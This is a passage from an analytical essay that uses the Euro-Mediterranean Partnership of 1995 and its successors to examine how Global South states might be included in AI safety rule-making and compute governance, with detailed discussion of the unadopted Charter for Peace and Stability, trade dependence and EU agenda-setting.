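# What the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership suggests about including the Global South in AI governance

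## The Partnership of 1995 and the AI questions it is compared with

The Euro-Mediterranean Partnership was a framework for cooperation between the European Union and its neighbours on the southern and eastern shores of the Mediterranean. Foreign ministers founded it at a conference in Barcelona on 27 and 28 November 1995, so it is also called the Barcelona Process. According to *Launch of Euro-Mediterranean partnership*, a notice from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, the founders were the 15 states then in the EU, 11 Mediterranean states and the Palestinian Authority. The eleven were Algeria, Cyprus, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon, Malta, Morocco, Syria, Tunisia and Turkey. The EU excluded Libya because of its connection to the Lockerbie airliner bombing (Johansson 2002, *The distant neighbors*). The twelve non-EU members, called the Southern partners, were a mixed group. Israel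 was already fairly rich, and Cyprus and Malta joined the EU in 2004.

Two decades after the Partnership began, Youngs (2015), in *20 Years of the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership*, concluded that virtually none of the ministers' ambitions had been realised, apart from "some islands of achievement". Governments are now attempting something similar for artificial intelligence, with common rules between the states that build the technology and the states that mostly do not. The Mediterranean attempt, counting its successors, has run for thirty-one years, which is long enough for people to have debated thoroughly what went wrong.

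### What the ministers signed

The Euro-Mediterranean Conference's *Barcelona Declaration* (1995) is a political declaration, not a treaty, so no court could enforce it. Officials nicknamed its three parts "baskets".

In the political and security part, the signatories undertook to respect human rights, develop the rule of law and democracy, and settle their disputes peacefully. But the clause on democracy also recognised each member's right to choose and freely develop its own political system, and a few lines later the signatories promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. Governments that wanted reform and governments that did not could therefore both cite the text. The signatories also agreed to pursue a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to consider military confidence-building measures that might eventually lead to a Euro-Mediterranean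 pact. The only date set for any of this was early 1996, when senior officials would start meeting.

The economic part was far more concrete. The Euro-Mediterranean Conference set 2010 as the target date for a free-trade area covering most trade between the members. Each Southern partner would sign an agreement with the EU, and the Southern partners would sign others among themselves. Tariffs on manufactured goods would end on timetables still to be negotiated. Trade in farm goods, which several Southern partners were keen to sell in Europe, would open only "as far as the various agricultural policies allow". The EU's heads of government had also agreed to set aside 4,685 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) for 1995 to 1999, in addition to loans from the European Investment Bank.

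The social, cultural and human part covered exchanges between universities, journalists, city governments, young people and religious bodies, as well as migration, terrorism and drug trafficking. The Southern partners accepted responsibility for taking back their nationals who were in Europe illegally, under agreements that each would negotiate separately. The EU side agreed to protect the existing legal rights of migrants living lawfully in the EU.

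The Partnership's foreign ministers would meet periodically, next in one of the twelve partner countries. A committee of senior officials, with one representative from each Southern partner and a small team for the whole EU, would prepare those meetings. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would do the preparatory and follow-up work.

The day after the conference closed, The Independent called the promises "somewhat vague" and said it was unclear how far the members could keep them, especially the pledge to remove most trade barriers within 15 years.

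### Why it happened then

Part of the Partnership's design came from a plan that had failed five years earlier. In September 1990 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the East-West forum that had produced the Helsinki accords of 1975, met on the Spanish island of Majorca. The Los Angeles Times' *European Security Conference Opens* reported that Italy and Spain would press for attention to Mediterranean security, in which the threat of war in the Persian Gulf had created fresh interest. The two governments wanted a standing Mediterranean version of the Helsinki conference but did not get one. According to *1990 CSCE Meeting on the Mediterranean*, a short record kept by the OSCE, the conference's successor, delegates affirmed that European and Mediterranean security were closely linked and then spent their time on subjects such as statistics, solar energy and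 water use. The meeting's report, quoted in Munuera (1994), said that a separate gathering would discuss generally accepted rules for the region "when circumstances permit".

Johansson traces the Partnership's economic core to an abandoned plan for free trade with the Maghreb (north-west Africa), and its political and social parts to the Spanish-Italian proposal. The Helsinki process had also grouped security, economics and human contacts into "baskets", but the EU added trade and aid on a scale that Helsinki never had.

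By 1995 the Cold War was over, and the EU wanted to stop treating its southern neighbours as clients. The Commission wrote in 2000, in a passage that Johansson quotes, that the EU had wished to get away from a pattern in which it made proposals and its partners "either accepted or rejected them".

The EU was also preparing to admit the former communist states of central and eastern Europe, and its southern members, particularly France and Spain, worried that the east would take up the whole agenda. The budget reflected this trade-off, as EU leaders settled the funding for eastern Europe and the Mediterranean together at their June 1995 summit (Bulletin of the European Union, 1995). Johansson adds that some European governments hoped the Partnership would console neighbours they did not intend to admit. Morocco's 1987 application had already failed, and some hoped that Turkey might accept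 a customs union and stop pressing for membership.

The peace process also helped make the Partnership possible. Israel and its Arab neighbours had begun talks at Madrid in 1991, and Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had signed the first Oslo accord in 1993. Miguel Ángel Moratinos, later Spain's foreign minister, remembered the signing of the Declaration as a time when people hoped for lasting peace. It is hard to see how Ehud Barak, Yasser Arafat and the Syrian foreign minister would have signed the same text without Oslo. Youngs describes the Partnership as a way to lock in the regional benefits of a reconciliation that everyone expected, so it was vulnerable if the reconciliation failed.

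Security was a motive as well as hope. The European Commission's *Establishing a Euro-Mediterranean Partnership* (1994), the proposal from which the conference grew, opens with the EU's "strong interests in terms of security and social stability" in the region. Algeria was in civil war at the time. The Southern partners chiefly wanted market access, investment and know-how, and according to Pierini (2015), in *The Changed Regional Environment Since the Barcelona Conference of 1995*, they also expected better cultural and social understanding. Youngs writes that several of their governments signed without enthusiasm, largely because they saw few alternatives. Morocco at first resisted any region-wide framework.

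Pierini calls the result a "project between equals" and stresses that the two sides prepared it jointly for nearly a year, which was unprecedented. But the Commission had published its own design in October 1994, thirteen months before the conference, so a European draft already existed when the joint work began.

### What came after

The EU never formally ended the Partnership, but kept building new frameworks on top of it. In 2004 it launched the European Neighbourhood Policy, which also included eastern neighbours such as Ukraine and worked through a separate action plan for each country. In July 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, hosted the Paris summit that founded the Union for the Mediterranean. The Union had one president from the north and one from the south, a secretariat in Barcelona and a programme of practical projects. Pierini thinks Sarkozy essentially wanted to shelve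 the Barcelona Process in favour of private investment and say much less about how governments behaved. After some diplomatic rows, the EU folded the new body into the old framework. It revised the Neighbourhood Policy in 2011, after the Arab uprisings, to offer more to governments that reformed more, and again in 2015, when wars in Syria and Libya had made stability the top priority.

The current framework is the Pact for the Mediterranean, which the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief set out in the policy paper *The Pact for the Mediterranean* (2025) on 16 October 2025. The two sides launched it in Barcelona on 28 November, the Declaration's thirtieth anniversary. It covers ten partners, which are the original twelve minus Cyprus, Malta and Turkey, plus Libya. It again has three parts, now called pillars, one for people, one for economies, and one for security, preparedness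 and migration management. Political reform, which shared a basket with security in 1995, has no pillar of its own. Human rights and good governance get a paragraph near the start, as something that will "underpin" the rest. Partners may choose which initiatives to join.

The first action plan followed in April 2026, with 21 actions: eight on people, four on the economy, and nine on security and migration. The European Commission's (2026) announcement quoted Dubravka Šuica, the commissioner for the Mediterranean, who called it "a true partnership of equals". By November the Commission had added nine more actions, six of them economic. *El Plan de Acción actualizado incluye un total de 30 acciones* (2026), a summary by the European documentation centre at the University of Almería (CDE Almería), describes the largest venture so far, a platform for renewable energy and power grids with a planned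 investment of €25 billion.

On 26 November 2026 the Union for the Mediterranean, now with 43 members, held its foreign ministers' forum in Barcelona. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Ayman Safadi, Jordan's foreign minister, co-chaired it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and neighbouring leaders mark 31 years of Mediterranean partnerships* (2026). Four days later Furness (2026), in *The EU's Mediterranean promises meet its budget battles*, tied the Pact's survival to the talks over the EU's next long-term budget. If that is right, the southern countries in what is meant to be a partnership of equals depend on a negotiation in which they have no vote.

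### The AI terms

Writers on AI governance usually divide the world into a Global North and a Global South. The Global South is, loosely, Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia. The Global North is roughly the older industrial economies of North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and a few others. The labels are crude. India has a large software industry and trains its own models, while many African states have hardly any data centres. China often places itself with the South, though it is one of the two leading AI powers.

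Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a rule for frontier AI applies to a set of systems that changes every few months. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models.

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A person may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks. A system may malfunction in a setting where malfunctions do serious damage, or it may pursue aims that its developers did not intend and resist correction. Much of the work is technical and takes place in companies and research institutes. AI safety rule-making is the part that happens between states, whose officials try to agree on how to test dangerous systems, which standards to use, who must report an incident and to whom, and what limits to set.

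Compute, or computing power, depends on very large numbers of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute in one long run, and each answer the model then gives uses a little more. A country without much compute therefore cannot train such a model itself, and has to rent foreign capacity even to run one at scale.

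Compute governance means controlling or allocating advanced chips and data centres to shape who can build and run AI. Governments find compute easier to govern than most other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few firms can make the best ones, whereas anyone who has a program can copy it. A government can restrict access to compute by refusing an export licence, or widen it by paying for a public data centre and giving researchers from poorer countries time on it. It can also attach conditions to the licences it grants and to the use of its data centres.

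### The question

A trade and security partnership may inform AI rules because in both cases the richer states hold what the others want, which was access to markets and aid in 1995 and is chips and advanced models now. The richer states also draft most of the norms and then ask everyone else to adopt them.

Adopting a rule can mean accepting it as one's own or merely obeying a rule set by someone else. Shared norms, as used here, are rules of conduct that all members say they accept as their own. A stall occurs when governments declare norms but then fail to turn them into binding texts, domestic law or changed behaviour. The Partnership stalled in this sense on most of its agenda. Which causes of the stall would recur if governments tried to bring the Global South into AI safety rule-making, or to govern its access to compute, and how would anyone know?

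What the Partnership suggests about AI governance depends heavily on why it stalled. Johansson, writing during the second Palestinian uprising, repeated a common view that there would be little real progress until the conflict in the Middle East was settled. If that conflict was the main cause, the Partnership has little to teach about AI, unless the rivalry between the United States and China plays the same part. If the main cause was the power gap between the EU and its Mediterranean partners, the way the EU used its rewards, or its habit of putting security first when aims clashed, the warning applies much more directly to AI, because none of those causes is specific to the Mediterranean.

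These explanations lead to different expectations, some of which can be checked against public records. One can look up who wrote the first draft of an AI safety text and whether an objection from a Southern government changed it. One can also check whether promised chips arrived, what the recipient had to do to get them, and whether any rule became domestic law. The record for AI is only a few years long, so some of these checks will be inconclusive.

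## Shared norms: what was promised and what was adopted

A government can obey a rule for years without thinking it right. Moroccan exporters meet EU product standards because European customs officers would otherwise turn their goods away. For Morocco, those standards are imported rules, written by the EU. Governments can also cooperate out of common interest without sharing norms. Two governments that both fear bombings may exchange police files while disagreeing completely about how to treat prisoners, and they may stop when the fear passes. A signature is even weaker evidence of shared norms, since it shows only that signing looked better than refusing at the time, as it did to several Southern governments in 1995.

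It is harder to tell when governments share a norm. The best test is probably whether a government follows the rule when it would benefit from breaking it and nobody would punish it for doing so. A state shares a norm against torture if its own courts convict police officers who torture, whether or not a European ambassador is paying attention.

### Why anyone expected the norms to spread

The EU hoped that long contact would lead the Southern partners to accept its norms as their own. Adler and Crawford (2004), in *Normative Power*, set out the theory behind this hope and call the Partnership probably the hardest case for it. They build on Karl Deutsch, the political scientist who in 1957 described "security communities", groups of countries that no longer regard war as a way of settling their disputes. Members, such as the Scandinavian countries, may keep their armies and sovereignty, but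 they hold "dependable expectations of peaceful change".

Such a community grows in steps. Governments trade and meet often, and their officials begin to follow the same practices, such as taking disputes to court. They can then predict each other's behavior, which builds trust, and people slowly come to think of themselves as belonging to a region as well as a nation. Adler and Crawford doubt that winning a moral argument can create such a community, because the parties to the worst conflicts disagree about what justice is. They expect shared habits to come before shared beliefs. Even a government that copies a European practice for the money may eventually believe in it.

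The EU starts this process through what the political scientist Ian Manners called "normative power" in 2002. Adler and Crawford quote his definition, the ability "to shape conceptions of 'normal'". Manners argued that the EU tends to act on norms abroad because it is itself founded on them. Adler and Crawford contrast this approach with the American reliance on military force after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

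Former communist states in eastern Europe rebuilt their courts and parliaments to EU specifications, which supporters of the theory could cite as evidence, but those states were going to join the EU. In 2003 Chris Patten, then the EU's commissioner for external relations, called the promise of membership the EU's most successful foreign policy instrument, and added that the EU could not go on using it. Most of the Southern partners never had that promise. Adler and Crawford paraphrase the EU's offer to them as "take this money, the norms, and the practices, go create your own region". They did not expect a Mediterranean security community in their lifetimes.

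*Security cooperation at the regional level* (Attinà, 2002) describes a more modest goal, a "regional security partnership", in which states that are still divided agree on measures to make violence less likely. They need not share values at the start, only the view that their problems cross borders. Attinà says such a partnership begins with a fundamental agreement on principles, but truly exists only once the governments add operative agreements that create procedures. The Barcelona Declaration was the fundamental agreement, and the Charter for Peace and Stability would have been the first operative one.

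Attinà's distinction can be extended to four stages. Governments *declare* a norm when they sign a political text containing it. They *codify* it when they agree on a further text that sets definite duties or procedures, usually a treaty. They *enact* it when they change their own laws, budgets or institutions to match. Officials *practise* it when they follow it routinely, even when it is inconvenient. The stages do not always come in order, since officials sometimes practise what no treaty requires. A stalled norm is one that is declared, and perhaps codified, but goes no further.

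### The Charter for Peace and Stability

The Charter began as the pact mentioned in the Barcelona Declaration. Its model was the Stability Pact for Europe, proposed by the French prime minister Édouard Balladur, in which European governments promised in 1995 not to settle border and minority disputes by war. Attinà thinks that pact had little practical effect and that people soon forgot it, which makes it an odd model. The eastern European governments also had a good reason to sign it, because they hoped to join the EU.

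The Southern partners asked to drop the word "pact", and "charter" replaced it (Selim 1999, *Some Conceptual Issues in the Projected Euro-Mediterranean Charter for Peace and Stability*). The ministers were to settle the charter's basic elements at Malta in April 1997, but the Middle East peace process had broken down the year before and they could not agree. They also failed to approve a list of confidence-building measures (Attinà 2000, *Partnership and Security*), which are steps such as telling neighbours about a military exercise in advance so that they do not mistake it for an attack.

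From a meeting in Palermo in June 1998, the diplomats preferred to speak of "partnership-building measures", a looser term that could cover a seminar. Ortega (1999), in *Military Dialogue in the Euro-Mediterranean Charter*, observed that they had avoided the words "military", "defence" and "armed forces" in virtually everything the Partnership produced. Avoiding these words made it hard to write a security agreement.

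In April 1999 the foreign ministers met in Stuttgart and welcomed guidelines for the Charter. The Euro-Mediterranean Conference of Foreign Ministers' *Chairman's formal conclusions* (1999) describe a document that would strengthen political dialogue, build good-neighbourly relations and provide for preventive diplomacy, or stepping in before a dispute turns violent. The members would take every decision by consensus. The ministers told their officials to finish the text before the next conference, and promised to approve it "as soon as political circumstances allow".

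Selim, an Egyptian political scientist, objected that autumn to most of the important points in the guidelines. One of their principles was non-interference in the settlement of current conflicts, so the Charter would deal only with future wars. This was defensible, since the United States was already sponsoring the peace talks and the EU had no single policy on the region's conflicts. Selim replied that governments in the middle of a conflict care little for a forum that ignores it. The guidelines also focused on democracy, human rights, terrorism, crime and illegal migration, which are mostly matters inside the southern states, and hardly mentioned territory or the military balance. Selim also considered them one-sided on nuclear weapons, because the drafters asked the Southern partners to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty without mentioning the British and French duty to disarm.

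Selim's deeper argument was that Cold War Europe, from which the EU had taken its method, began building confidence only after both blocs had accepted its borders. West Germany accepted the Polish frontier in 1970 and recognised East Germany soon afterwards, and the superpowers signed their first treaty limiting strategic arms in 1972. The Helsinki conference opened in 1973. The eastern Mediterranean had no such agreement on borders, so a charter for "stability" would favour those content with the status quo, and many Arabs thought it would give Israel time to absorb the territories it occupied.

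Attinà instead attributes the deadlock to a gap between security cultures. European governments had learned through the Helsinki process to treat openness about their armies, and even their human rights records, as part of security. Arab governments had never managed security jointly through institutions, relied on national military power and state secrecy, and saw scrutiny of their domestic politics as interference. This explanation has some merit, but it does not fit well with Egypt's request in December 1998 for a part in shaping the European security model and in the OSCE's missions. A government that found cooperative security alien is unlikely to have asked for more of it. The dispute seems to have been at least as much about which subjects common rules would cover as about whether to have them. It is unclear how sincere the demands were, since Biscop (2005), in *The European Security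 Strategy and the Neighbourhood Policy*, points out that authoritarian governments also used the Arab-Israeli conflict to shore up their legitimacy at home.

In September 1999 the eight Arab partners met in Syria and agreed to implement the Charter only after a just and comprehensive peace. Officials in Brussels were more optimistic that November, and said just before the first meeting of senior officials devoted to the Charter that progress in the peace talks had improved the chances of a deal, according to a report on European Sources Online. The following March the officials were still debating concepts, according to the Agence Europe bulletin *Work resumed on draft Security and Stability Charter* (2000).

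The second Palestinian uprising broke out at the end of September 2000, and the ministers met at Marseille seven weeks later, without Syria and Lebanon. Agence Europe's *Marseilles conference, taking into account difficulties in Middle east* (2000) reported that Hubert Védrine, the French foreign minister and chair, opened the meeting by regretting that the draft had not moved forward. By the close he seemed to think the whole project premature, according to Agence Europe's *4th Ministerial Conference is finished with undertaking to open in-depth dialogue* (2000). The Euro-Mediterranean Conference of Foreign Ministers' *Presidency's formal conclusions* (2000) records that the ministers put off adoption "owing to the political context" and told their officials to finish the text for a time when the situation permitted.

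The ministers never adopted the Charter, though nobody voted it down. Their Marseille conclusions gave it several paragraphs, although Attinà mistakenly wrote that it had vanished from them. At Valencia in April 2002 they renewed the officials' mandate so that the Charter could be adopted "as soon as the political situation allows", almost the words they had used three years earlier. The uprising cannot be the whole reason for the failure, because the officials had been stuck on basic concepts six months before it began. Their text was already "non legally binding", so even adoption at Marseille would have got the Charter only part of the way onto the second rung.

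### Democracy, trade and southern links

The governments did write human rights and democracy into the EU's association agreements, the bilateral trade treaties at the core of the Partnership. Ten years on, Biscop found that these clauses were very general and that nobody had ever invoked them. The Southern governments had learned to talk about democracy but had made very little progress towards it. When the Tunisian president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, won re-election in October 2004 with more than 90 per cent of the vote, the EU raised no real objection. Biscop also cites Youngs's observation that reform had gone little further in the Arab states inside the Partnership than in those outside it, such as the Gulf monarchies. This comparison is about as good as the subject allows, though the Gulf states also differed in many other ways, including their oil money.

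Tunisia later democratized through domestic protest, some of it against a government that Europe had treated as a model partner. After the 2011 revolution, it wrote a democratic constitution and held competitive elections, but it became less democratic after President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

Free trade got further than anything else that mattered to the finance ministries. The EU concluded association agreements with nearly all the Southern partners, and the signatories codified and enacted tariff cuts on manufactured goods. The region-wide free trade area due in 2010 never appeared because nobody joined the bilateral agreements together. Youngs writes in *The Long Retreat from Euro-Mediterranean Integration* (2019), published by the Barcelona research institute IEMed, that the EU opened its market more than the Southern partners opened theirs, but few southern firms could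 take full advantage. Free trade largely left out farm goods and services, and non-tariff barriers remained.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Mediterranean share of the EU's external trade | 4.5% | IEMed, 2019 |
| Share of EU exports | 4.9% | IEMed, 2019 |
| Share of EU imports | 4% | IEMed, 2019 |
| Share of the EU's foreign direct investment | 1.3% | IEMed, 2019 |
| Southern partners' trade with one another, as a share of their trade | about 10% | Biscop, 2005 |
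| The same | under 5% | IEMed, 2019 |

Youngs adds that the EU's percentages had not changed significantly over the years. Judging by share is slightly harsh, because trade across the Mediterranean grew in absolute terms and fast-growing economies elsewhere push down every other region's share. But the ministers had promised deep integration, and a flat share of under five per cent falls short of that. The fall in trade among the Southern partners from 10 to under 5 per cent may partly reflect differences in which countries were counted and how. Both figures are far below the EU's share of their trade, which Biscop put at more than half.

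After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the EU offered Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia more ambitious agreements that would also cover services and regulation. By 2019 Egypt and Jordan had not started talks, Morocco had broken them off after a court ruling about Western Sahara, and Tunisia was resisting some of the terms. Meanwhile, three eastern European states had concluded similar agreements and put most of them into effect. They hoped to join the EU, which recalls Patten's worry about what the EU could offer a neighbour it would not admit.

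The Southern partners also promised to open their markets to each other. The ministers conceded at Marseille that this had "only just begun", and they welcomed a plan by Morocco, Tunisia, Egypt and Jordan for a free-trade area. The four signed an agreement to create one at Agadir in 2004, so the norm reached the second rung among them. Biscop argues that little followed because Southern governments mostly saw the Partnership as a way to manage their own relations with Brussels. The idea of a Mediterranean region came from the EU, and few policy-makers or academics in the south thought in those terms.

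### What did work

Many of the Partnership's smaller initiatives did operate, and some still do. By 1999 officials were running programmes on heritage and youth exchange, a film and broadcasting scheme was about to pick its first projects, and statisticians from both shores of the Mediterranean were working together through a programme called MEDSTAT. Members of parliament from across the region held their first joint forum in Brussels in October 1998.

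Biscop counted a few security measures that the governments had carried out by 2005. They had named contact points in each foreign ministry and run training seminars for diplomats. They kept a register of the agreements between them, told one another which arms control and human rights conventions they had joined, and started a pilot project on disasters. Biscop calls these measures mainly declaratory, and none of them involved military cooperation or crisis management.

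The research network EuroMeSCo, which links foreign policy institutes around the Mediterranean, had forty member institutes and twenty observers by 2004, according to a note in Soltan (2004), in *Southern Mediterranean Perceptions and Proposals for Mediterranean Security*. Adler and Crawford call it a leading example of "seminar diplomacy", the practice of letting officials and experts talk informally until they understand each other. The network has outlasted most of what it was set up to discuss, and in August 2026 it published *The Return of Syria to the Euro-Mediterranean Cooperation Arena* (2026), a study of how the EU might deal with Syria, which boycotted the Marseille meeting.

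These links are a real achievement, but they are awkward for the theory that regular contact produces shared norms, because thirty years of it should have produced some in politics and security. Youngs found that the network of regional contacts had survived, and even grown denser, while delivering little tangible cooperation. A defender of the theory could answer, perhaps rightly, that the contact was mostly between people who already agreed, such as academics and curators, and seldom reached the interior ministries. At Marseille the ministers regretted that they had not made full use of the social and human side of the Partnership.

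### Was there ever anything to fail?

The Partnership's goals may have been too vague for "failure" to mean much. An "area of peace and stability", for example, has no clear point of completion. Tunisia, the first Southern partner to sign an association agreement, told the Marseille meeting that the Partnership's aims were "scattered", according to Agence Europe. Ortega thought four years was too short to judge a project of this size, and Adler and Crawford were thinking in decades.

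Some of the promises were specific. The free-trade area had a date, which the members missed, and the Charter was a document that governments could either adopt or not. The promise with a sum of money attached fared best. By the Stuttgart meeting, the EU expected to commit the full amount by the end of 1999, although at Marseille the ministers complained about how slowly the money was paid out. The project was not merely slow, because its aims have also shrunk. Carnegie Endowment's *EU Pact for Mediterranean* (2025) describes an agenda that is "no longer one of ambitious convergence or shared values". *Continuity and change in Euro-Mediterranean governance* (2026) attributes the original Partnership's lack of momentum to a Europe too preoccupied to lead and Southern governments that engaged only to a limited extent.

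The objection does hold for democracy. A government that jailed its opponents could still cite the 1995 text in its defence. The governments had only ever agreed on wording, so it is misleading to say that a shared democratic norm failed. Adler and Crawford make a similar point when they blame the Partnership for focusing too much on form and procedure and too little on content.

The political scientist George Joffé argues, more suspiciously, that the norms always hid a security purpose. On this view, the EU wanted stability on its southern border and planned to achieve it by developing the southern economies until fewer people wanted to leave. Plenty of evidence supports this. *The EU's framing of the Mediterranean (1990-2002)* (2017) finds that political and security considerations gained weight in EU policy from 1990, well before Barcelona, and links this partly to the violence in Algeria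 and the effects of the Gulf War. Adler and Crawford, who are much more sympathetic to the project, also list fear of immigration and terrorism among the EU's main motives.

However, "covered" is too strong, since the Commission had openly stated its security interest in 1994. Adler and Crawford also see no contradiction between a selfish motive and a real norm. The EU wanted stability and pursued it in the way it knew best, by building a region. The test between the two readings is how the EU behaved when its norms conflicted with its security, and its silence over Ben Ali's election supports Joffé's. But the farm trade weakens his reading too. If the aim was to create enough work in North Africa to keep people at home, the obvious step was to buy more of what North African farmers grew. The EU kept those markets largely closed, which suggests that in 1995 it was not willing to give up much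 for security either.

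## Asymmetric power: who set the agenda

The EU could keep its farm markets largely closed and still get the Southern partners to agree, because most of them needed the rest of its market far more than it needed theirs. Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how this kind of dependence creates influence. If trade between two countries stopped, each would lose what it gains from that trade. When one would lose much more than the other, its government has a reason to be accommodating, even if the other has made no threat.

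A country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much they trade and on how easily the partner can replace the goods. A country that stops selling crude oil therefore usually does more damage than one that stops selling textiles, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew a related distinction in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is *sensitive* to another if a break would hurt it at once, and *vulnerable* if the break would still hurt after its government had done what it could to adjust. Vulnerability gives the other side more influence, since a government can often wait out temporary harm.

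Asymmetric power here means that one side of a relationship would lose much more than the other if it ended. A difference in size alone does not create it. Algeria's economy is tiny beside the EU's, but southern Europe could not quickly replace Algerian gas, so Algeria's dependence is much less one-sided than Tunisia's. Asymmetric power can be used to coerce, but it exists even without threats, because a Tunisian trade minister already knows how much the country relies on exports to the EU. Expertise is a separate advantage. A ministry with three trade lawyers may accept a foreign draft because nobody has time to write a better one, even if the two countries hardly trade. Hiring more lawyers would help with that, but reducing unequal dependence requires finding more customers.

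### What Tunisia and the EU would each lose

In 2025 the EU bought 73.2 per cent of Tunisia's exports and supplied 49.6 per cent of its imports, according to the European Commission, while Tunisia accounted for 0.5 per cent of the EU's trade with the world. This unequal dependence has little to do with who runs a surplus, since trade between them was nearly balanced. Tunisia sold the EU €13.4 billion of goods and bought €12.6 billion.

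Tunisia sends 73.2 per cent of its exports to the EU, while the EU sends roughly 0.5 per cent of its exports to Tunisia. If that trade stopped, Tunisia would have to sell about 3.7 times as much to the rest of the world to make up the loss, and the EU about half a per cent more. Morocco sent 67.7 per cent of its exports to the EU in 2024 and would have to triple its other sales if it lost that market. It made up 1.2 per cent of the EU's goods trade, according to the European Commission.

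The break would also affect the EU. Machinery and appliances make up 44.5 per cent of its imports from Tunisia, and some European factories would stand idle while they waited for parts. But those factories could probably find other suppliers within a year or two, while Tunisia has no other rich market of 450 million people nearby. In Keohane and Nye's terms, both sides are sensitive, but Tunisia is far more vulnerable.

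However, nobody in the trade talks was proposing to end the trade, so each side could expect to keep what it already had if the talks failed. The EU and Tunisia opened negotiations on a deeper agreement in October 2015, held a fourth round in the spring of 2019, and then put the talks on hold. Tunisian factory goods still enter the EU duty-free. Tunisia gave up a chance of better terms for its farmers and service firms, but *Toward a Fairer EU-Tunisia Agricultural Partnership* (Louati, 2026) cites an estimate that the deal could have cut the value added by Tunisian agriculture by 8.3 per cent. The EU gave up a slightly larger share of a small market. The 73 per cent figure therefore overstates the EU's leverage in those talks.

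Unequal dependence matters more when the weaker side could lose something it already has, which was closer to the Southern partners' situation in 1995. The EU already admitted most of their industrial goods duty-free under its general scheme for developing countries, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The Political Economy of Governance in the Euro-Mediterranean Partnership* (2009), the final report of a Commission-funded project with researchers from both shores. The EU had granted that access unilaterally and could revise it without the partners' consent. A treaty would secure it, so a government that refused to sign would have remained exposed to changes in EU policy while its neighbours and competitors gained treaty protection.

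### One draft, many separate negotiations

The EU's advantage began with the drafting of the Barcelona Declaration. According to Lannon's *Bilateral Dynamics and Multilateral Perspectives in Euro-Mediterranean Relations (1995-2010)*, EU officials wrote the draft and consulted the partners before the conference. The Commission then served as the Partnership's secretariat without involving Southern officials in its decisions, and no Southern partner held a presidency. Committees of the member states and EU institutions decided how to spend the aid, which came through an EU programme called MEDA.

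Later texts also began as EU proposals. After their 2019 round of talks on the deeper agreement with Tunisia, the two sides published negotiating texts that the EU had put forward. allAfrica's *European Union Remains Trusted Partner Despite Global Trade Tensions* reports that in May 2025 the EU's ambassador in Tunis described the coming Pact for the Mediterranean as a proposal that the Commission had presented to its neighbours and that could still include their suggestions.

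Each Mediterranean government then negotiated alone, facing the Commission and every member state, of which there were 27 by the time Lannon wrote. The EU signed six of the bilateral trade agreements between 1995 and 2002, with Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU evaluates impact of trade chapters of Euro-Mediterranean Association Agreements*.

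European governments had interests as varied as those of the Southern partners, but they settled their differences inside the EU before meeting the Southern governments. According to Freie Universität Berlin's report, the south had no equivalent body. The Southern partners also competed for shares of an aid budget that the EU had already fixed. Of the €3.3 billion the EU set aside for them from 2007 to 2010, only €343 million, about a tenth, was for projects involving several countries. The researchers say this left each government with a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice, and that most accepted reluctantly and individually.

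Economists call the resulting pattern "hub-and-spoke", with the EU as the hub. A factory in France can sell duty-free in both Tunisia and Egypt, while a factory in Tunisia can sell duty-free in France but may face a tariff in Egypt. An investor who wants to serve the whole region therefore has a reason to build in France. The governments later softened this effect by agreeing on common rules of origin, the tests that decide which country a product comes from. Under the system they created in 2005, a Tunisian firm can sew shirts from cloth woven in another member country and still export them to the EU as Tunisian, if the necessary agreements are in place.

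The south was already divided, so the EU did not have to divide it. Some governments preferred to deal with Brussels separately, and Israel in particular saw the Neighbourhood Policy as a way to move closer to Europe without waiting for its neighbours. Nothing stopped the Arab governments from presenting a common position, as the Berlin report concedes. Dealing with ten partners separately also had a drawback for the EU, which had to find terms to satisfy each of them. But its procedures gave the partners little reason to act together, and the separate aid allocations discouraged them from doing so.

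### What was on the table

Outside industrial goods, the EU and its partners opened their markets much less. Farm goods were subject to quotas and exceptions, talks on services began late and moved slowly, and there was no free movement of workers. Services made up almost 60 per cent of the economy in most Southern partners, but only about 4 per cent of their exports to the EU in 2004. In many services the supplier has to travel to the customer, as a Moroccan engineer would to a building site in Lyon. The EU resisted opening its market to this kind of trade and would discuss only visas. Lannon blames a lack of political will among the member states, and sees a contradiction in promoting an integrated regional economy in which workers cannot move.

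According to Freie Universität Berlin, negotiators made progress only where agreement would upset no powerful group on either side. European farmers had enough influence to put the whole Partnership at risk, so there was little progress on farm trade. The armies and security services of the Southern partners had similar influence over their own governments, and blocked any security initiative that might reduce their power. Both sides could therefore keep subjects out of the negotiations, but the Southern governments excluded reforms the EU wanted from them, while the EU excluded concessions that would have compensated them for those reforms.

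Olive oil best illustrates the farm dispute. It makes up 40 per cent of Tunisia's agricultural exports, and the EU admits 56,700 tonnes a year duty-free. The EU raised this quota temporarily in 2016 and 2017, after the terrorist attack at Sousse drove tourists away from Tunisia's beach hotels. Louati, an ecologist whose paper the EU helped to fund, argues that Tunisian oil otherwise mainly fills gaps in Europe's own supply. Tunisia exports most of its oil in bulk, so European companies earn the margin on bottling and branding. For fruit and vegetables, the EU also sets an "entry price" and raises the duty when imports threaten to sell below it, which removes much of the advantage of lower prices. Tunisia got fairly open access for dates and prickly pears, which hardly compete with European crops.

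### Which side opened more

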